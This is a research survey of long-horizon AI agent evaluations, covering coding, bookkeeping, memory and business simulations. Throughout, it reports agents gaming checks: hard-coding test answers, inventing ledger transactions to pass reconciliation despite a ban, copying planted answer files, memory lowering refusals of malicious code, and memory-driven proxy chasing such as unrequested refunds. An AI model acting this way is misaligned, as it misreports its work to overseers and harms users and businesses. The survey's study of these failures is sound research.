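An honest mistake is a failed attempt to meet the requirement, as when the agent cut the line endings out of a patch in python_unidiff. A failed test shows the error, and the agent's record of actions usually shows what it was trying to do. A narrow fix handles the cases in front of the agent and few others, like the parse_crontab change that passed two steps' tests and then failed on an unrelated task. Finding a narrow fix requires checks beyond those cases, but these checks can't show whether the agent knew its work was incomplete.

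To call a shortcut knowing, evaluators also need evidence that the agent had this information and took the shortcut anyway. For example, the agent may have broken an explicit rule, written down its reasons, or used a planted opportunity that has no innocent use. A lack of written reasons proves little, because models can leave out what drove a choice.

### What has to happen for length to help

A longer test exposes a shortcut only under three conditions:

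1. **Its effect persists.** SWE-bench discards every edit, so this never happens there.
2. **A later step depends on the missing work.** If the agent hard-codes answers in one corner of a program and every later request concerns another corner, nothing breaks.
3. **The scorer sees the result.** If the later check has the same weakness as the earlier one, the agent can use the same shortcut again.

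*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. Agents could run a visible set of tests, while a held-out set combined the same features in ways they never saw. In one extreme case, the agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers there. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

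If someone had then asked for a new feature and supplied visible tests for it, Codex could have added more rows to the table. Ten such steps would have revealed no more than a single step. The held-out tests exposed the trick without a second step. Longer tests are most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody thought to write a test for, provided that later work needs what the shortcut left out.

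### A year of bookkeeping

AccountingBench, published by Penrose in July 2025, is the clearest example of shortcuts in a longitudinal test. An agent closes the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, one month at a time for a year. Closing the books means recording the month's transactions and confirming that the accounts agree with outside records such as bank statements. The agent's balances are compared with those calculated by certified public accountants.

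Members of Penrose's team described the set-up in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. The agent received the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions, and it could query the data, run Python and write its own tools. The conversation restarted every month, but the agent could look up its earlier decisions and comments. A reconciliation check required it to account for any difference between its ledger and the bank statement.

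After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPAs', according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Claude and Grok 4 stayed in the CPAs' range for the first few months. Later, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose's accuracy chart also overstates typical accuracy, because it shows the best of three runs.

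Agents kept passing the reconciliation check even as their books became inaccurate. When the numbers did not balance, they sometimes invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones to close the gap. One agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference."

Suppose the agent records a customer's $2,000 payment twice in March, so its ledger shows $52,000 in the bank while the statement shows $50,000. If it invents a $2,000 expense, the two balances match. They will keep matching in later months because the cash balance is now right, but revenue and expenses are both $2,000 too high. A scorer will notice this only by comparing those accounts with the CPAs'.

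Now suppose the agent closes the gap by recording a real $2,000 payment in March, though the money won't leave the bank until April. The March books balance. In April, the payment appears on the bank statement, but it is already in the ledger from March, so the gap returns. The ordinary monthly check is then enough to show that something is wrong, but not what caused it.

Some errors in AccountingBench look like honest mistakes. Claude filed a hosting bill under software subscriptions, even though the ledger held earlier examples of how to classify hosting costs. The invented transactions are better evidence of knowing shortcuts, because the instructions ruled out gaming the check. The team found that this warning reduced the behaviour at first but that models eventually ignored it. One team member thought the errors looked "more reward hacking vs pure hallucinations" (reward hacking means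 earning a good score without doing the intended work). That is only an impression, so it's unclear how much of the half-million-dollar error came from shortcuts.

The test's length probably also caused some of the shortcuts it exposed. In the first month, opening balances were clean and discrepancies were easy to trace. In later months, an agent might find that a bank account's opening balance differed from the statement by more than $100,000. Honest reconciliation was then much harder, so faking it saved more work. Having agents close a late month from the CPAs' books as well as from their own would help show how much of the gaming came from errors carried over from earlier months.

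More recent accounting tests use newer models but provide little evidence on this. Woosung Chun, finance chief of DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.2% on 101 accounting workflows, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes tasks each set in a fictional company frozen at the end of a month, so the agent never has to start the next month with the books it has just closed.

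Mercor's analysis of failures also shows how hard it is to judge intent. A model may find a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of its final entry. The omission could be a lapse or a way to avoid a difficult problem, and it's impossible to tell which from the entry alone.

### Do coding agents game tests more over a sequence?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to comparing short and long tests directly. Agents attempted data-processing and optimisation steps singly and in chains of up to seven, where each step needed files from the one before. In one chain, the agent finds a suspicious period in a log, extracts the requests made during it, and matches them to other records. Agents generally took shortcuts more often in longer chains, with a sharp rise at five steps.

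Some of that increase would occur even if agents were no more inclined to cheat, because Thaman counts a whole chain as one observation and longer chains offer more chances to cheat. With a constant 2% risk per step, gaming would turn up in 2% of single steps but in about 13% of seven-step chains ($1 - 0.98^7$). Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, which is the first that the grader scores on hidden data. Agents can check their own work on the first four. The samples were also small, with five chains of each length for each of 13 models, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

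Thaman also made harder versions of the steps without adding new ways to cheat, and all 13 models cheated more often on them. This supports the suspicion about AccountingBench, since damage from earlier actions can also make honest work harder.

Rules applied to the agents' logs, rather than failures at later steps, identified the gaming. Of the cases where a model's reasoning was available, 72% included an explicit rationale, but a rationale is not always an admission. In one run, the model o3 found a file of precomputed answers beside its task and copied them. The instructions did not forbid this, and models typically presented such moves as a sensible way to save time. Copying the answers is a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence of a knowing violation than a fake transaction that the instructions had banned.

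Shortcuts can also recur across tasks that don't depend on each other's results. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with full memory of the earlier games and the answer hidden in a file. Agents often didn't open the file until they had played several games, so a one-game test would have missed those cases. After opening it once, they nearly always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but another explanation is that an agent that has found the file no longer has to look for it.

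*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides better evidence on intent. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade the only way of passing it, so any agent that passed had broken the rule. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on one problem were more than twice as likely to cheat on the next as agents that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect seems to have come from the conversation itself.

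In another of Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. That is a bad sign for agents that build on their own work, though the researcher had supplied the cheat. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

None of these experiments has agents extend their own program while they can see tests that they could pass by taking shortcuts. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents extend their own code over two to ten stages of one feature. Success fell from 62.7% at the first stage to 28.5% when tests covered the whole feature in the final code. But the agents got no outside test feedback, so they had no test results to aim for, and the drop in success doesn't show how much of it came from shortcuts rather than mistakes.

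### How often does it happen in single tasks?

Single-task studies show that agents game checks even without a sequence of tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,300 attempts at very long tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another language. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Rates of gaming vary enormously between studies, and so do the definitions of it.

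| Study | What carried over | Rate of gaming | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Files from earlier steps, in the chains | 0% to 13.9%, by model | Suspicious actions in the logs |
| Vaid | The conversation | 70% after seeing an accepted cheat, 32% otherwise | Passing a faulty test by forbidden means |
| Roth and colleagues | Memory of earlier games | 17.2% of three-game runs, averaged over 12 models | Use of a planted opportunity |
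| Desai and colleagues | Nothing | 10.2% of runs submitted an exploit | An AI judge's reading of the full record |
| *BAITBENCH* | Nothing | 20.8% to 76.1%, by model | A judgement that the submission relied on a shortcut |

Subtracting the single-task rates from the others would be meaningless because the tasks, the available shortcuts and the judges all differed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in BAITBENCH, while its successor, Opus 4.7, submitted exploits in only 0.5% of SWE-Marathon runs. No published study appears to have counted the shortcuts coding agents knowingly take when given the same tasks both from a clean start and on their own earlier code, with visible tests in both cases.

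Gaming can also develop over a single long session. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found 105 cases across 17 models and 38 tasks, and traced when the behaviour first became visible in 57 of them. In 27 of those 57, it appeared after the agent noticed something such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule. Some of the apparent effect of many tasks may therefore come from the agent having longer to look around.

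Studies also disagree on how much failure to count as gaming. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. The worst gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. But when the researchers read the code, they found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, agents had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test and only 35% of the held-out ones. That is closer to a narrow fix, and an honest programmer who found the combinations too difficult would also have a gap.

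An unclear task makes the judgement even harder, because it is less obvious what an honest solution would look like. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which used single programming problems, o4-mini and GPT-5 gamed tests more often on ambiguous problems, although only nine problems were ambiguous.

### Shortcuts that the test itself creates

Some cheating depends on how evaluators set up the test. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the models in Vaid's study, cheated on 7% of problems when working alone. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%), even though the rule against cheating remained.

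Hiding every test would remove that target, but Desai and colleagues kept some visible because agents would otherwise need unnaturally detailed instructions on such long tasks. They scored the final work with stricter hidden checks, which caught all 132 exploits that the audit found in submitted work, though the audit could have missed exploits that left no trace. Showing agents more tests doesn't reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

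Closing off opportunities worked better in Thaman's experiment. Measures such as removing stray answer files, protecting the grader and verifying each step cut gaming from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. Scores from the tightened version are more trustworthy, but they don't show what the same agent would do in an office where the answers were still accessible.

An agent may also be able to exploit simulated people. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a vending-machine business and a language model plays its suppliers. Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward promises no real business would believe. An agent might get cheap stock by promising enormous future orders, and its profits would then partly measure how readily the supplier's model accepts implausible promises. CEO-Bench instead uses explicit rules to decide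 almost everything. For example, a customer subscribes only if the product is good enough for the price, whatever the agent says.

The objection seems right about scoring, but real suppliers respond to persuasion, and a customer who follows a formula can't test whether an agent negotiates well or honestly. One compromise would be to let a language model write the supplier's replies while fixed rules limit the prices it can accept and enforce the agent's promises.

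Without such rules, this shortcut earns the agent more in a longer run. If a supplier agrees in the first week to sell stock at half price, the discount adds to the agent's profits every week after that. If the promised orders never come due, no later step depends on whether the agent places them.

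## What happens when an agent relies on its own notes and memories?

Besides code, documents and ledgers, an agent can inherit its own notes. After each task, many harnesses store a record of what the agent did or a lesson drawn from it. When a new task arrives, the harness finds the stored entries that look most relevant and adds them to the prompt. The agent then does the task with these entries in its prompt, and the harness stores the new result as well.

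Suppose the AccountingBench agent that filed a hosting bill under software subscriptions did so in March and stored a record of the decision. In April, it retrieves that record when the next hosting bill arrives, misfiles that bill too, and stores a second matching record. If this happens every month, its memory holds ten such records by December. Correcting the March ledger and deleting the March record would still leave the other nine in memory.

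A made-up example shows when this gets worse over time. Memory holds ten records, one of them wrong. For each new task the agent picks a record at random, copies it, mistakes included, and stores the result. After 90 tasks there are on average ten wrong records out of 100, so their number has grown tenfold while their share is still 10%. The share rises only if the agent makes new mistakes faster than it corrects old ones. Suppose it also errs on 5% of tasks where it picked a correct record, and never corrects a wrong one. The expected share of wrong records, $p_n$, then grows with the number of records $n$:

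$$p_{n+1} = p_n + \frac{0.05\,(1 - p_n)}{n+1}$$

About 28% of stored records are wrong by the thousandth. At the start, 14.5% of new results are wrong. But if a filter on what enters memory rejects four out of five wrong results and no correct ones, only about 3% of newly stored records are wrong, and the share of wrong records falls as memory grows.

### Copying in a driving agent

Evidence that agents copy their records this closely goes back to *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested three agents: EHRAgent answered questions about health records, CIC-IoT Agent identified attacks on a network, and AgentDriver planned a car's path for the next three seconds. AgentDriver began with 180 correct examples and worked through 2,000 traffic situations, retrieving the single most similar record each time. A plan succeeded if it came close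 enough to the correct path. The researchers varied only what entered memory.

| What the agent stored | AgentDriver | EHRAgent | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40.5% | 16.9% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 32.5% | 13.0% | 60.0% |
| Results that an AI judge accepted | 37.0% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 50.9% | 38.9% | 63.3% |

AgentDriver performed worse when it stored everything or relied on the AI judge than when it stored nothing. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Whether it helps or hurts the agent depends on whether the stored record is correct.

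To isolate the effect of errors, they replaced each stored path with the correct one and let AgentDriver retrieve the same records. Its success rate rose immediately. When the agent stored everything or used the AI judge, it fell further behind this corrected version over the run, as one would expect if errors were spreading. With the strictest filter, the gap shrank and eventually disappeared. However, that filter compares each result with the right answer, which an agent at work rarely has.

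### Can an error outlive the note that caused it?

Storing a lesson is riskier than storing a record because the agent applies what it learned from one experience to tasks that may be different. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, add that a bad lesson may come back after it is deleted, which they call error reproduction. The agent's records still include the actions it took based on that lesson, so it may write the same lesson again when it later searches the records for new ones.

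Their experiment used three open models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. In each of ten rounds, agents did 50 training tasks and updated their memories, and the researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents on separate tasks. Agents that stored only lessons finished with an average success rate of 49.0%, those that stored lessons and records with 49.3%, and those that stored only records with 53.5%. Agents using the researchers' own design, Anti-Persistence, reached 59.9%. These agents kept the records, wrote a lesson for the current task when past results suggested one would help, and discarded the lesson afterwards.

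The paper's title overstates these results. An agent without any such memory averaged about 41%, so every kind of memory helped on average. But agents did worse when they kept lessons than when they discarded them. In the most direct comparison, agents wrote lessons for the current task in the same way, then either discarded or stored them. Storing them lowered Llama-4-Scout's score by 28.0 points on the household tasks and 12.3 on shopping. Scores for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points.

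A bad lesson could cause these losses through repeated direct use, so they don't show that errors passed from old lessons to new ones. Wang and colleagues also traced where lessons came from. They flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons descended from a flagged one were more likely to be flagged themselves, in one case by 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents that retrieved either old or new lessons for those tasks would succeed less often. Wang and colleagues don't report group sizes or claim that the pattern proves causation.

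It is also unclear how much harm a wrong lesson usually does. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong lessons reduced its score by about one task, but its success rate without lessons was already too low to fall much further.

### Harmless experience and unsafe behaviour

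Memory can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it for malicious code. Adding the strategies to the prompt lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%.

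The same researchers found agents that pursued a proxy for success. A customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. A medical agent whose memory showed good ratings for reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Across 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the highly rated behavior against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time. Without memory, none of the seven models did so in any case.

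Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking. Unlike the agents that invented transactions in AccountingBench, this agent breaks no stated rule, and it may take the ratings as evidence of what its employer wants. The researchers wrote the biased memories themselves, so the 60% measures how agents use a biased memory, not how often they would build one.

In one simulation, a service agent handled 100 customers in a row, and the researchers tested it on ten questions after every ten customers. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single scenario, and in another run the change might come earlier or not at all, but a 50-round test would have missed it here.

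In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models built up memories from only harmless web or household tasks, and all of them then carried out more harmful requests. GPT-4o, for instance, complied with 37% of harmful browser requests before it had any memory and 51% afterwards. When the researchers removed the memory and padded the instructions to the same length, the figure was 38%, so the increase evidently came from the memory's content rather than the longer prompt. Entries from completed tasks describe how to proceed, and hardly ever when to stop. Retrieving more of them made agents less safe.

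However, part of the increase in unsafe responses occurred because memory made the agents more capable. In the household tests, the researchers read cases where an agent responded safely without memory but unsafely with it. In 18–39% of these cases, depending on the model, memory had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. Without memory, the agent had seemed safe because it couldn't complete the task.

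In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of the rise came early in the sequence, so a fairly short test would detect it as long as the agent started the test with a memory. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current agents.

Two simple countermeasures partly helped. Storing examples of refusals limited unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%.

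### Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Filtering depends heavily on who does the judging, and so does deletion. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it more than $n$ times and the average score $u$ of the resulting work was no higher than a threshold $\beta$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \le \beta, \qquad k > n$$

All three agents improved when the scores came from correct answers. With scores from an AI judge, EHRAgent gained 0.7 points, but AgentDriver lost 3.0 and CIC-IoT Agent lost 7.6, because the judge sometimes discarded good records. Deleting records only because the agent seldom used them was safer. With the strict storage filter in place, this shrank memory by 60–83% and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points.

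A more demanding approach is to test a lesson before keeping it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each lesson must state when it applies, what to do, what should happen and how to check. One lesson might be to fill in both dates before searching for a round-trip flight. The agent tries the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 chosen to expose overuse (such as a one-way booking) and 16 old tasks the agent already solves. To enter memory, the lesson must raise the average score on the first group by at least 3 points, fail on none of the second (the limit is 5%, and one failure in 16 is 6.25%) and lower the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If the failures are all on one kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's conditions and tries once more.

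In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed. Another 101 improved the agent's performance on the tasks they were meant for, so a filter that tested only for improvement would have accepted them. The system rejected them, and they failed 23% of the overuse cases on average. Of the lessons that the full system kept, 3.6% later made the agent worse on other tasks. That share was 10.6% when the researchers left out the overuse tests and 9.4% when an AI judge replaced the automatic checks.

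Sixteen tests are still so few that a lesson failing in one out of ten such cases has about a 19% chance of passing them all ($0.9^{16}$). The method also needs suitable tasks with automatic checks, and studying it takes a lot of computation. Tang and colleagues used about 555,000 model calls and 841,000 checks for their reported experiments.

Consolidation merges or replaces lessons as new ones arrive. In Song, Wu and colleagues' *Hippo* (2026), the agent attempts each task eight times. The system compares the attempts to work out which decisions mattered, then checks the resulting lesson against related ones in memory. In one task, the agent had to add members to a project on GitLab, a site for hosting code. Only one of the eight attempts succeeded, partly because a link labelled as an invitation led to documentation. With the lesson from those attempts, the agent succeeded in all eight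 attempts at each of four similar tasks that it had previously failed every time.

Song and colleagues also tested memory systems over a long sequence of coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents using Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, two existing systems that mostly accumulate entries, at first did better than an agent without memory but later did worse, so both systems would have looked helpful in a test that stopped early. After 400 tasks, the agent using Hippo succeeded on 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of 50 unseen ones. Hippo held 83 entries, while the other two systems held 270 and 665.

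Giving an agent more freedom to edit its memory did not help. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, an agent that could repeatedly rewrite its old lessons scored 54.6%, while an agent with no memory scored 64.2%. Results also got worse when the system learned only from pass or fail labels, with no judge evaluating the agent's reasoning. With only those labels, an agent could answer "N/A" after an incomplete search, happen to be right, and store the search as a success.

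The table gives each remedy's gain over the closest available comparison. The gains can't be ranked because the tasks and starting points differ.

| Remedy | Compared with | Gain in success | Cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store only correct results (Xiong and colleagues) | Storing every result | 18.5 points for AgentDriver | A reliable check of every result |
| Delete records that led to poor work (Xiong and colleagues) | The same storage filter without deletion | 0.9 to 4.3 points | The same reliable check |
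| Discard lessons after use (Wang and colleagues) | Storing only records | 6.4 points | 9.3 model calls per task, against 9.5 |
| Test lessons for overuse (Tang and colleagues) | The same system without those tests | 2.4 points on WebArena, 3.0 on AppWorld | 16 extra test tasks per lesson |
| Merge and replace lessons (Song and colleagues) | Only adding lessons | 2.8 points on WebArena, 14 to 16 after 400 coding tasks | $2.17 per task, against $1.93 with no memory |

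A simpler alternative to all of these is to let the agent try again. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8% on single attempts at the same sites. When an agent can tell which attempt worked, retries may therefore do as well as a carefully managed memory. Song and colleagues recommend retries as a standard baseline for this reason.

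### Telling bad notes from bad files

In most of these experiments, only memory carried over between tasks, because each task came with its own files or simulated world. In the coding tests with fresh sessions, only the files carried over. An agent that manages a project for months inherits both, and either could make it fail.

Evaluators can separate the two by resetting one and keeping the other. They save the agent's files and notes after step nine, then run step ten from all four combinations. With made-up success rates, the results might be:

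| | Agent's own notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own files | 50% | 70% |
| Clean files | 80% | 90% |

The agent's files alone lowered its score by 20 points and its notes alone lowered it by 10, but together they lowered it by 40. The 10 points beyond the sum of the separate effects are an interaction, $(50 - 70) - (80 - 90) = -10$. It could arise if a note describes a broken function as finished, so the agent doesn't check it. Resetting only the files or only the notes would not reveal this interaction.

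A reset can make accurate notes misleading. For example, a note might give the correct file for the date parser, but the clean version of the project might not have that file. Repairing the agent's own files would avoid this better than swapping in the developers' version. Removing the notes also removes any help they gave, so the 10-point loss is the net effect of their help and harm. A run with corrected notes, like the corrected driving records, would isolate the harm caused by errors, and padding the prompt would control for length.

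The agent's notes must also be stored separately from its work. In the training environments of *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), the agent writes a file about the state of its task before the harness clears the conversation. That file is stored in the same workspace as everything else, so resetting the whole workspace would erase both the notes and the work.

Researchers already use parts of this design. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) reports tests of agents with either their "workspace" or their "global" memory store switched off. Agents did better with only the workspace store on one benchmark and with only the global store on another, where the difference was less than a point. This comparison separates the effects of two kinds of notes, but it doesn't separate the effect of notes from the effect of files.

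*No Reset* (2026) makes a broader comparison by removing the resets between tasks in two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, while leaving the tasks and scoring unchanged. Accuracy fell for some models and held steady for others. Agents saved effort by reusing scripts and earlier knowledge, but they also carried unchecked assumptions into later tasks. Further runs that reset only the files or only the notes would show whether those assumptions do more harm through the files or through the notes.

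## How well do agents run a simulated business over hundreds of days?

An agent that runs a business inherits cash, customers and a reputation from its earlier actions, along with its files and notes. CEO-Bench puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left at the end. If the balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

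The agent manages the company by writing Python scripts that can call 34 tools, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*. The tools let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. It can also search a database of 19 tables covering orders, subscriptions and support tickets.

The database doesn't contain what the agent most needs to know. The simulator has 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a budget and a standard of quality that the agent never sees. An ordinary customer accepts a plan only if the price is within budget and

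$$Q_{\text{perceived}} \ge Q_{\text{required}}(\text{price})$$

The required quality rises with the price. The customer's surplus is the left side minus the right. A customer who would accept several plans takes the one with the largest surplus.

The agent has to infer these preferences from what customers do. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that sorted customers by plan and join date. Of the plan A customers who had joined by day 70, 71% had cancelled at renewal, compared with 3% of those on plan B. The agent used these rates to predict the next week's income.

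### What happens after a cut in support spending?

Suppose the agent cuts the operations budget, which pays for customer support and keeps the service reliable.

1. The saving reaches the cash balance the same day.
2. Support staff close fewer tickets, and outages may become more likely.
3. Open tickets and outages lower the quality that customers perceive. Unhappy customers file more tickets, which adds to the backlog.
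4. When a customer's monthly bill comes due, the customer cancels if no plan offers enough quality for its price.
5. Dissatisfied customers damage the company's reputation within their group, and cancellations damage it further. Some of this spreads to related groups.
6. Fewer new customers arrive.

The damage takes time to appear because each customer's satisfaction $S$ is a running average:

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{surplus}_t$$

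With a made-up $\lambda$ of 0.9, a customer's satisfaction would stay above zero for six days after their surplus fell overnight from +10 to −10. It would recover just as slowly once the agent restored the budget.

In simplified form, the number of new prospects is

$$\text{prospects} = R \times M \times (\text{advertising} + \text{referrals})$$

where $R$ is reputation and $M$ stands for market conditions such as the season and the state of the economy. A 10% drop in reputation therefore means that the same advertising brings in 10% fewer prospects. Referrals also fall as customers leave.

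A harmful spending cut can leave a company with more cash for months. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 subscribers paying $25 a month, and a cut saves $1,000 a day but drives away an extra 5% of subscribers each month. After three months of 30 days, the company has saved $90,000 and lost about $72,500 in revenue. After five months, it has saved $150,000 and lost about $175,500. The example leaves out effects on reputation and new customers, which would make the losses exceed the savings sooner. The same cut on day 410 would raise the agent's score, because the run ends before the losses exceed the savings.

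### Which models made money?

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only three models finished any run with more than $1 million.

| Model | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
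| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |
| Rule-based program, no AI model | $15,756,408 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. Bad luck in the market can't easily explain this, because all the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events. Each part of the simulator also drew its random numbers separately, so that a choice in one area wouldn't change events in another. Sol therefore faced much the same market when it made $11 million as when it failed. The runs must have diverged mainly because Sol made different decisions, and its earlier decisions shaped the company it had to manage later.

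Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones. An agent that gets rich one time in three and otherwise goes bankrupt has a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts ($1 - (2/3)^3$), but an owner who entrusted a real company to it would get only one attempt.

The first version of the results, from June 2026, had much higher scores than the current version, which replaces it. The Decoder reported $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. The rule-based program earned $15.76 million in both versions, so a harder simulated market probably doesn't explain the drop.

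Better agents were more willing to spend early and targeted their spending more precisely. Fable 5's best company had about $626,000 left by day 30 because the agent had invested in customers, development and capacity. It directed 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Targeting helps because simulated competitors copy general improvements more easily than targeted ones. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their own cash four weeks ahead with much smaller errors than three of the weakest models.

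The simulation's length alone doesn't explain the failures. When Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days and told the agents about the limit, no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. But investments in this market pay off slowly, so a 50-day run may mostly test whether an agent avoids them.

The harness also made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' minimal harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day there, perhaps because Claude Code and Codex come with instructions written for programming.

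### Is the rule-based program a fair opponent?

The program that beat every agent follows a fixed plan. It sets its prices once and serves a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day advertising to it. It adds or removes capacity as usage changes, and stops optional spending when cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates.

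But the program had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the seed the agents faced and reported the best one, whereas each model had three attempts. The program also buys advertising on the channel listed as most effective in the simulator's own table, which the agents can't see. Its win shows that a simple plan could earn more than any agent did, but not that an agent could easily have found that plan.

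*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, but a fairer one in that its fixed strategies used only information available to the agents. The agents ran a simulated cross-border shop with products and supplier terms taken from Alibaba.com. The strongest fixed strategy earned more than twice what the best of 15 models earned on average, and 51% of the agents' runs lost money. The strategy's designers presumably understood the simulator better than a newcomer would, but the result supports the view that agents miss profits they could have made.

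Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company in CEO-Bench could end with as much as $2.2 billion. They assume success with all 26 customer groups, then multiply the total by 0.49 to allow for friction. No strategy has come close to that amount, so the rule-based program is a more useful comparison.

### How much can an agent earn from a vending machine?

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a simpler business, a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

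In the original Vending-Bench, from 2025, agents sometimes misread delivery schedules or forgot orders and never recovered. The leading models no longer break down this way. Andon Labs found that they keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The second version is harder because suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. But it also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders.

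Since the rules changed, balances from the two versions aren't comparable. On the second version, a line fitted through successive record-holders rises by $822 a month. These were the highest average balances in late September 2026, combining the leaderboard with the newer results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
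|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

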